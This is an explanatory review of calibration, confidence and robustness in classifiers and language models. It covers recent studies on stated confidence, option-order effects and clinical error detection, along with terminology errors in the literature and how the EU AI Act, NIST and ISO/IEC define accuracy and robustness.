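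Whether token probability or stated confidence is better calibrated can depend on the prompt, even when the answers stay the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each short answer and its stated confidence fixed. They measured the answer's token probability first after a prompt containing only the question, then after the original prompt, which had also asked for a confidence. Across five models and four data sets, the average token probability was 0.149 after the first prompt and 0.732 after the second. The better-calibrated source changed in eight of the 20 combinations of model and data set. The token probabilities also ranked the answers differently. Their AUROC for separating right from wrong answers rose from 0.568 to 0.757, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. A reported token probability is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

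### Training after pretraining

In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give better answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after this second stage on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but the average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22 when they used the instruction-tuned models in the usual chat format. Without that format the ECE was 0.19, so the training did most of the damage. (Their ECE covers the probabilities of all four options, so it is not comparable with the figures above.)

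Proper scoring rules suggest one reason. Suppose "A" is the right label for 70% of the cases that a model can't tell apart. Pretraining normally uses the logarithmic score, which is best when the model gives "A" a probability of 0.7. Now suppose further training gives a reward of 1 for every correct answer. If the model answers "A" with probability p, its expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,

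which is highest when p is 1. The reward pushes the model towards certainty, although it has learned nothing new about these cases.

Experiments fit this account. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed a Llama model through three stages of further training, which used example answers, human preferences and rewards for verifiably correct answers. Confident errors reached 3.8% after the last stage, 13.7 times the level in the pretrained model. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning raised accuracy more than training on example answers did, but it left the models overconfident. The models trained on examples were much better calibrated.

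Developers can also train for calibration directly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports how one such training method affected several confidence scores. One score averages the stated confidence of the samples that gave the most common answer. The training cut its ECE from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones.

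What models learn from such training may not transfer to new subjects. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other domains they tracked how concentrated the model's answers were. Even a trained confidence score may therefore mostly measure sharpness on unfamiliar material, and it could miss errors that the model makes consistently.

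### New wording, new label

There is no obvious distance between two wordings of a question, so language models have no direct equivalent of the robust radius. Researchers instead choose a set of harmless edits to the prompt and count how often the label changes.

For *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Another model reworded the instructions in three ways, keeping the definitions and thresholds the same. The new labels agreed with the originals for 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of tasks. Some of the changes could be ordinary variation between runs, since a model can answer identical prompts differently. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%.

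The order of the options can matter more than the wording. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that a decision model called Laya gave a different answer to 25.8% of questions when only the order of the options changed. Further training on shuffled options reduced this to 7.2%, or to 0.5% when combined with a different input layout.

Hu swapped the answer letters for "flag" and "do not flag" in 12 combinations of model and data set. In four of them, a model that had mainly missed harmful items now mainly flagged harmless ones, or the reverse. Rewording the policy had this effect in only one combination. The most extreme case was OLMo-2-7B, whose task was to flag immoral actions. Swapping the letters raised the share of acceptable actions it flagged from 3% to 73%, and the share of immoral actions from 20% to 98%. It answered "B" for more than 80% of the items both times, so its labels depended more on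 the letter than on the text.

Some newer models are much less sensitive to order. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asked several models each question 33 times, 12 of them with the options reversed. Listing an option first made models choose it only 2.1 percentage points more often, and in 82.7% of cases a model gave the same answer all 33 times. But GPT-5 mini showed order effects of up to 23 points in one set of follow-up questions, so a developer can't assume that a recent model is free of them.

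Further training may also make a model more sensitive to wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive than the pretrained version, but both models are now old.

### When the stated confidence changes

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence scores change when they should, using ten wordings of the instructions with 11 language models. When the answer kept its meaning, stated confidence typically varied by only one or two percentage points between wordings.

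This apparent robustness arose largely because the models stated similar confidence whatever they answered, even when their confidence should have changed. Xia and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and compared the confidence stated for each. On two of the data sets, the difference in confidence between answers with different meanings was only about 0.03 and 0.07 larger than the difference between answers with the same meaning. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.61 on the second data set.

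The paper also reports a simulated score that depends only on how hard the question is. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. But every answer to the same question gets the same score, so it can't help anyone choose between a right answer and a wrong one.

Other small changes do shift the score. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models an answer either as their own or as a message from the user, then asked how likely it was to be correct. Models were more confident in the same answers when these were presented as their own, by an average of 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage and 27 points when they chose a phrase such as "very high". Presenting the answer as the user's therefore reduced overconfidence. Part of the improvement in ECE comes from the design of the test, which asked about all four options in turn. Three quarters of those answers were wrong, so almost anything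 that lowered confidence would have improved ECE.

Deliberate changes to a prompt can also alter stated confidence. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that models rarely stated low confidence and that the largest shifts usually came when the answer changed too. Instructions about how confident to be had a very large effect. Monitoring only the labels would miss some of these shifts, as it would with attacks on the confidence of image classifiers.

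### Finding errors in clinical text

Sharma, Patel and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, compared ways to find wrong diagnoses. Their main test used 669 published case reports with seven possible diagnoses and six open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their own method reverses the usual question:

1. The language model writes invented case descriptions for each possible diagnosis.
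2. A second model turns these and the real report into lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, which are close together when texts have similar meanings.
3. The method starts with many candidate diagnoses, keeps those whose invented descriptions are close to the real report, and repeats this with stricter limits.
4. Each diagnosis gets a probability equal to its weighted share of the remaining candidates.

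They then ranked the predictions by entropy. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed method | 96.0% | 0.923 |
| Token probabilities ("model logits") | 46.4% | 0.760 |
| Stated probabilities | 53.6% | 0.695 |
| Agreement among eight rewordings | 52.0% | 0.694 |
| Agreement among repeated samples | 76.7% | 0.584 |

Agreement among repeated samples was the most accurate of the four baselines but the least useful for identifying its own errors. Sharma and colleagues explain that a model's samples can all agree and still be wrong if they share a bias or lack the same evidence. Their sampling temperature of 0.2 probably made this worse, since it turns even moderate preferences into near-unanimous answers. Agreement among rewordings gave a better ranking, as the example of the woman's tumour suggests, although the two baselines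 made different errors.

The AUROCs make the comparison look clearer than it is, because the proposed method changes the labels as well as the scores. It made about 27 errors in 669 cases, compared with about 359 for token probabilities, so the two AUROCs measure ranking on different sets of errors. To correct for this, Sharma and colleagues subtract the AURC of a perfect ranking from each method's AURC, as Shin and Kim did. This leaves 0.0037 for their method and 0.110 for token probabilities, a thirtyfold gap that they attribute entirely to better ranking.

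But this corrected score still depends on accuracy. A random ranking would have an excess of about 0.04 at 96% accuracy and about 0.36 at 46%. The proposed method has roughly 9% of the excess that a random ranking would have at the same accuracy, token probabilities have 31% and repeated samples have 75%. The proposed method still ranks its errors best, but its advantage over token probabilities is about threefold.

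Much of that advantage may come from the embeddings. With Mistral-7B, Sharma and colleagues also tried a simple classifier that compares the report's embedding with a typical embedding for each diagnosis. After temperature scaling on labelled cases, it was 96.4% accurate and had an AUROC of 0.950, compared with 0.922 for the proposed method. The proposed method needs no labelled cases, though, which could matter for a rare disease.

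The baselines were also weak. One medical model, AlpaCare-7B, got 5.4% of the cases right when its label came from token probabilities, well below the 14% expected from guessing among seven diagnoses. A current model would probably make far fewer errors, and these results don't show how well one could find them from its token probabilities or stated confidence.

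## Where does the literature confuse the notions?

A clinical text classifier can be accurate and still give little sign of which answers are wrong, but papers often blur such differences in a single phrase. Some authors state a fact about many predictions as if it applied to one. Others use a word that has another meaning in a neighbouring field, or measure one notion and draw a conclusion about another. A few extra words would correct most of these mistakes.

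### From many patients to one

Perez-Lebel and colleagues collected misleading descriptions of calibration, most of them from well-cited works. They blame ambiguous terms, incorrect plain-English definitions, and an unstated assumption that calibrated scores are close to the true probabilities. "Posterior probability", for example, can mean either the classifier's score or the true class probability.

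In *Applied Predictive Modeling* (2013), Kuhn and Johnson write that well-calibrated probabilities must "effectively reflect the true likelihood of the event of interest". For the woman with a predicted probability of 0.9, this suggests that 90% of women with exactly her features have a malignant tumour. Calibration requires only that 90% of all patients with a prediction of 0.9 have such a tumour, whatever their features. A correct wording is "among cases with the same predicted probability, the event occurs with that frequency".

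Gupta and colleagues (2020) write that a calibrated classifier's probabilities "match the true probabilities of correct class assignments". This is wrong if it refers to the true class probabilities, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues take it to, but correct if it refers to how often the classifier is right among cases with the same score. Adding "among cases with the same score" would remove the ambiguity.

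Garcin and Stéphan (2021) make a stronger claim, that calibration techniques aim to "map the predicted probabilities to the true ones". Recalibration maps each score to the frequency observed among the cases that received it. In the earlier cancer example, people whose true probabilities are 1 and 0.2 receive the same score of 0.6, and no map can turn that one score into both probabilities.

Flach (2016) defines calibration correctly, but adds that a calibrated classifier "approximates, in some sense, the class posterior". This is true in the sense that recalibration brings scores closer to the true probabilities on average, though it can make the scores of some people less accurate. Suppose the two equal groups in the cancer example had received a score of 0.8 instead of 0.6. The mean squared distance from their true probabilities would be (0.2² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.20. Recalibration lowers the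 score to 0.6 and the mean squared distance to 0.16, but for the people who certainly have cancer, the error doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

Equating calibrated scores with true probabilities misleads when a doctor knows more about the patient than the score, as doctors almost always do. Authors who equate the two may have in mind the ideal case, where everyone with the same score has the same true probability. Treating them as equal may also be a good approximation on familiar data, where Perez-Lebel and colleagues detected little grouping loss. And a doctor who knew only a patient's calibrated score of 0.6 could not name a better probability.

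A newer description has a milder form of the problem. Valdenegro-Toro explains calibration as meaning that confidence can serve as a proxy for accuracy or error. This works for a group of predictions, but a single prediction is either right or wrong. It would be safer to write that confidence matches the accuracy of a group of predictions with similar confidence.

People misread accuracy in the same way. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) discusses an app that claims to detect melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". A user could easily take this as the chance that the app is right about her own mole. But if two in every 1,000 moles were melanomas, an app that always answered "no melanoma" would be just as accurate and miss every melanoma. The developer should state how many melanomas the app found and how many harmless moles it flagged.

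### One word, several meanings

Lane calls the terminology of calibration research "somewhat inconsistent". The same is true of the other notions, and the table lists the meanings most likely to cause confusion.

| Word | Where it appears | What it means there | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Forecasting | Match between probabilities and frequencies | Calibration |
| Reliability | Engineering | Working without failure for a given time under given conditions | Failure-free operation |
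| Reliability | Advice about one prediction | Whether someone should trust it | The specific evidence for trusting it |
| Uncertainty | Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score | b(1 − b), where b is the base rate | Base-rate variance |
| Uncertainty | One predicted distribution | How evenly it spreads over the classes | Entropy of the prediction |
| Uncertainty | Ensembles | How much the models differ | Disagreement between models |
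| Calibrated | Theory of training losses | Minimising one loss at each input also minimises another | Pointwise consistent |
| Calibration set | Conformal prediction | Labelled cases that set the threshold | Held-out cases |
| Robustness | Security research | The class survives deliberate changes to the input | Input robustness, with the allowed changes |
| Robustness | Tests with noise or blur | Accuracy on damaged inputs | Accuracy on corrupted data |
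| Robustness | Use in a new setting | Performance on a different population | Performance under distribution shift |
| Robustness | Robustness quantification | The class survives changes to the learned probabilities | Model robustness |

Forecasters use "reliability" to mean calibration, and they call a plot of observed frequencies against predicted probabilities a reliability diagram. A forecaster who gives every patient a 0.5 probability of having a disease is perfectly reliable in this sense if half of them have it, although an engineer would not call a device reliable if it gave the wrong answer half the time.

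Engineers also have to move from a group to a single item. In a railway standard quoted by ERA, the EU's railway agency, an item's forecast reliability is an estimate based on comparable items and on what engineers know about its actual state. This is a good model for statements about one patient because it makes clear where the number comes from. A doctor could say that a probability of 0.9 comes from patients with similar scores, then add what is unusual about this patient.

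"Uncertainty" can change meaning within one introduction. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) defines it as variability in the confidence estimates, such as those from several models. It then mentions entropy as a common measure of uncertainty, although entropy describes the spread of a single distribution. If every model gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5, the variability is zero but the entropy is at its maximum. A writer can avoid the ambiguity by saying that the models agree that the classes are equally likely.

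The same paper describes an ideal in which correct predictions are always certain and wrong ones always uncertain. No classifier can reach this ideal when patients with the same features have different diagnoses, because it must give them all the same prediction and the same uncertainty, and it will be right about some and wrong about others. The ideal also conflicts with calibration. If 60% of these patients have cancer, calibration requires a confidence of 0.6 even for the correct predictions.

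Some papers build accuracy into the definition of calibration. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025), a study of models that predict numerical quantities, distinguishes calibration from recalibration, the process of improving it, but describes the calibrated state as "accurate predictions and reliable uncertainty". Calibration does not require accuracy, as the base-rate classifier showed. The study also found that calibration metrics often conflict, so a claim that one model is "better calibrated" should name the metric.

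#### Calibrated losses

The most confusing use of "calibrated" is in work on adversarial robustness, where a reader might expect it to concern probabilities. The number of errors is hard to minimise directly, so developers train on a smoother substitute called a *surrogate loss*. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, call a surrogate calibrated if minimising it at each input also minimises their target loss, which counts an error whenever a small change to the input could make the prediction wrong.

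The logarithmic score is strictly proper, which makes it ideal for calibrated probabilities, but it is not calibrated for the robust error of linear classifiers. It is convex as a function of the classifier's raw score, and Bao and colleagues prove that no convex surrogate is calibrated for that error.

Suppose patients with certain features have an even chance of a malignant tumour. The logarithmic score is lowest if the classifier returns 0.5, which puts these patients on the boundary between the classes. A tiny change to their features can then make the prediction wrong whatever the diagnosis, so the robust error is 100%. A classifier that put the same patients well to one side of the boundary would have a robust error of 50%.

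Bao and colleagues issued a corrigendum because they had used the wrong definition of a calibrated loss, although their main results still held. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2021) explains that the original definition compared the loss at one input with the lowest loss over all inputs, when it should have used the lowest loss at that same input. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) disproved a claim that calibrated surrogates always lead to the lowest robust error overall.

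Robustness has more meanings in this field than the table lists. Bao and colleagues mention robustness to outliers and to wrong labels in the training data. Some losses that work well with wrong labels are not calibrated for robust error. A tumour classifier that is robust to misdiagnoses in its training records may therefore have no protection against altered inputs. "Robust" is ambiguous unless the text states what the classifier is robust to, as in "robust to 5% wrong labels" or "robust to changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value".

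### Evidence for the wrong notion

A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not show that the uncertainty of each prediction is useful, though it is easily mistaken for evidence of this. *JUCAL* describes an "absurd" modification that brings the ECE to 0 and preserves accuracy, but discards all the information in the scores about individual cases. For example, a developer could make a classifier with 90% accuracy report a confidence of 0.9 for every prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about constant predictors.

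The ECE can also make a good method look bad. In *JUCAL*'s experiments, a method that came second overall on the other metrics was one of the worst by ECE. *JUCAL* still treats a very high ECE as a sign of inaccurate uncertainty, which seems right, but a low ECE is weaker evidence that the probabilities are useful.

*MedBayes-Lite* (2025) presents a clinical system that improved calibration without getting better at choosing which answers to withhold. The paper recommends reporting the two results separately, as Sharma and colleagues do when they test error detection directly. But the name of its "Clinical Uncertainty Score" is misleading, because the metric is a version of the ECE that gives more weight to more serious errors. "Severity-weighted calibration error" would be clearer.

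Authors also use the Brier score as evidence of calibration. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) calls it a calibration metric, but acknowledges that it does not usually reach zero under perfect calibration. Taken literally, this label would make forecaster C from the earlier comparison better calibrated than A, although only A was calibrated. A lower Brier score is evidence only of better probabilities overall.

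The two logistic classifiers with equal radii and the reworded question about the woman's tumour showed that high confidence is weak evidence of stability. A claim of stability should specify the changes tested, for example "the label stayed the same under nine of ten rewordings".

Accuracy under attack has the opposite problem, because it involves changed inputs but describes a whole test set. ISO/IEC (2023) address this in their standard on proving that neural networks are robust, where they too distinguish local from global robustness. In their example of local robustness, a network correctly classifies an image as a car, and a proof shows that it does the same for every rotation of up to five degrees. They warn that this guarantee does not extend to other samples.

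A proof for a test image therefore doesn't cover the next patient's scan. The developer can run a new proof on that scan, but can't confirm that it was classified correctly, because nobody knows the patient's diagnosis yet. A successful proof would show that no rotation of up to five degrees changes the predicted class, but not whether that class is right.

### What official texts leave out

Laws and standards mostly use "accuracy", "robustness" and "reliability", but they draw the boundaries in different places.

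| Text | Meaning of robustness | Where adversarial examples belong | Applies to a single prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Cybersecurity | No |
| NIST framework, chapter on trustworthiness | Maintaining performance in varied circumstances | Security and resilience | No |
| ISO/IEC standard on neural networks | Required behaviour when inputs change, naturally or deliberately | Robustness | Yes, as local robustness |

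*Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It suggests backup systems, which have little to do with a robust radius, as one way to achieve robustness. Under this article, a blurred scan would be a matter of robustness and a scan altered to fool the classifier would be a matter of cybersecurity, although researchers study both as input robustness.

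"Accuracy" has a broader meaning in the Act than in machine learning. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the Act's term covers how well a system performs its intended task, and that the Commission told the standards bodies not to confuse it with statistical accuracy. The civil-liberties group ICCL had warned in 2022 that a cancer classifier could have high accuracy and still miss many cancers.

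Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, justify their choice of metrics, and give figures for relevant groups of people. They could include a calibration error or a Brier score, but Article 15 does not require either. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses, including education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products, including many medical devices. A European standard on accuracy and robustness was still in preparation when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote. They expect it to set out procedures and leave the hard choices, such as acceptable error rates, to providers.

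The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines validation, reliability and robustness in a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which it is now revising. *Validation* means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for its intended use. *Reliability* means, as in engineering, performing without failure for a given time under given conditions. *Robustness*, which NIST also calls generalizability, is closest to performance under distribution shift.

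NIST defines accuracy as closeness to the true values, or to values accepted as true. This works for a predicted class, which a doctor can compare with the diagnosis, but less well for a predicted probability of 0.9, because nobody can observe the true class probability.

NIST took these definitions of reliability, accuracy and robustness from ISO/IEC's vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (2022). That document gives some terms several definitions for use in different fields, so citing it doesn't always settle what a word means.

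The ISO/IEC standard on neural networks comes closest to judging a single prediction. It defines *stability* as the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change, and one question it allows is how large the stable region is. For one patient, the answer is much like a robust radius. The standard defines *sensitivity* as the extent to which the output varies. According to a note on this definition, a more sensitive network is less likely to change its output when the input changes are informative. This appears to be a slip, because by the definition the network should be more likely to change its output.

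Article 15 and the NIST chapter do not mention calibration, sharpness or predictive uncertainty, and the ISO/IEC standard on neural networks does not define them. The omission matters when people act on probabilities. Suppose an update to the tumour classifier doubles the log-odds of every prediction. Accuracy and robust accuracy stay the same, but a woman whose predicted probability of malignancy was 0.2 now gets 0.06, so she falls below the referral threshold and her doctor no longer refers her. Under the Act's broad meaning of accuracy, this should count as a failure to perform the intended task, but the provider would notice it only with a metric that depends on the probabilities or the referrals.
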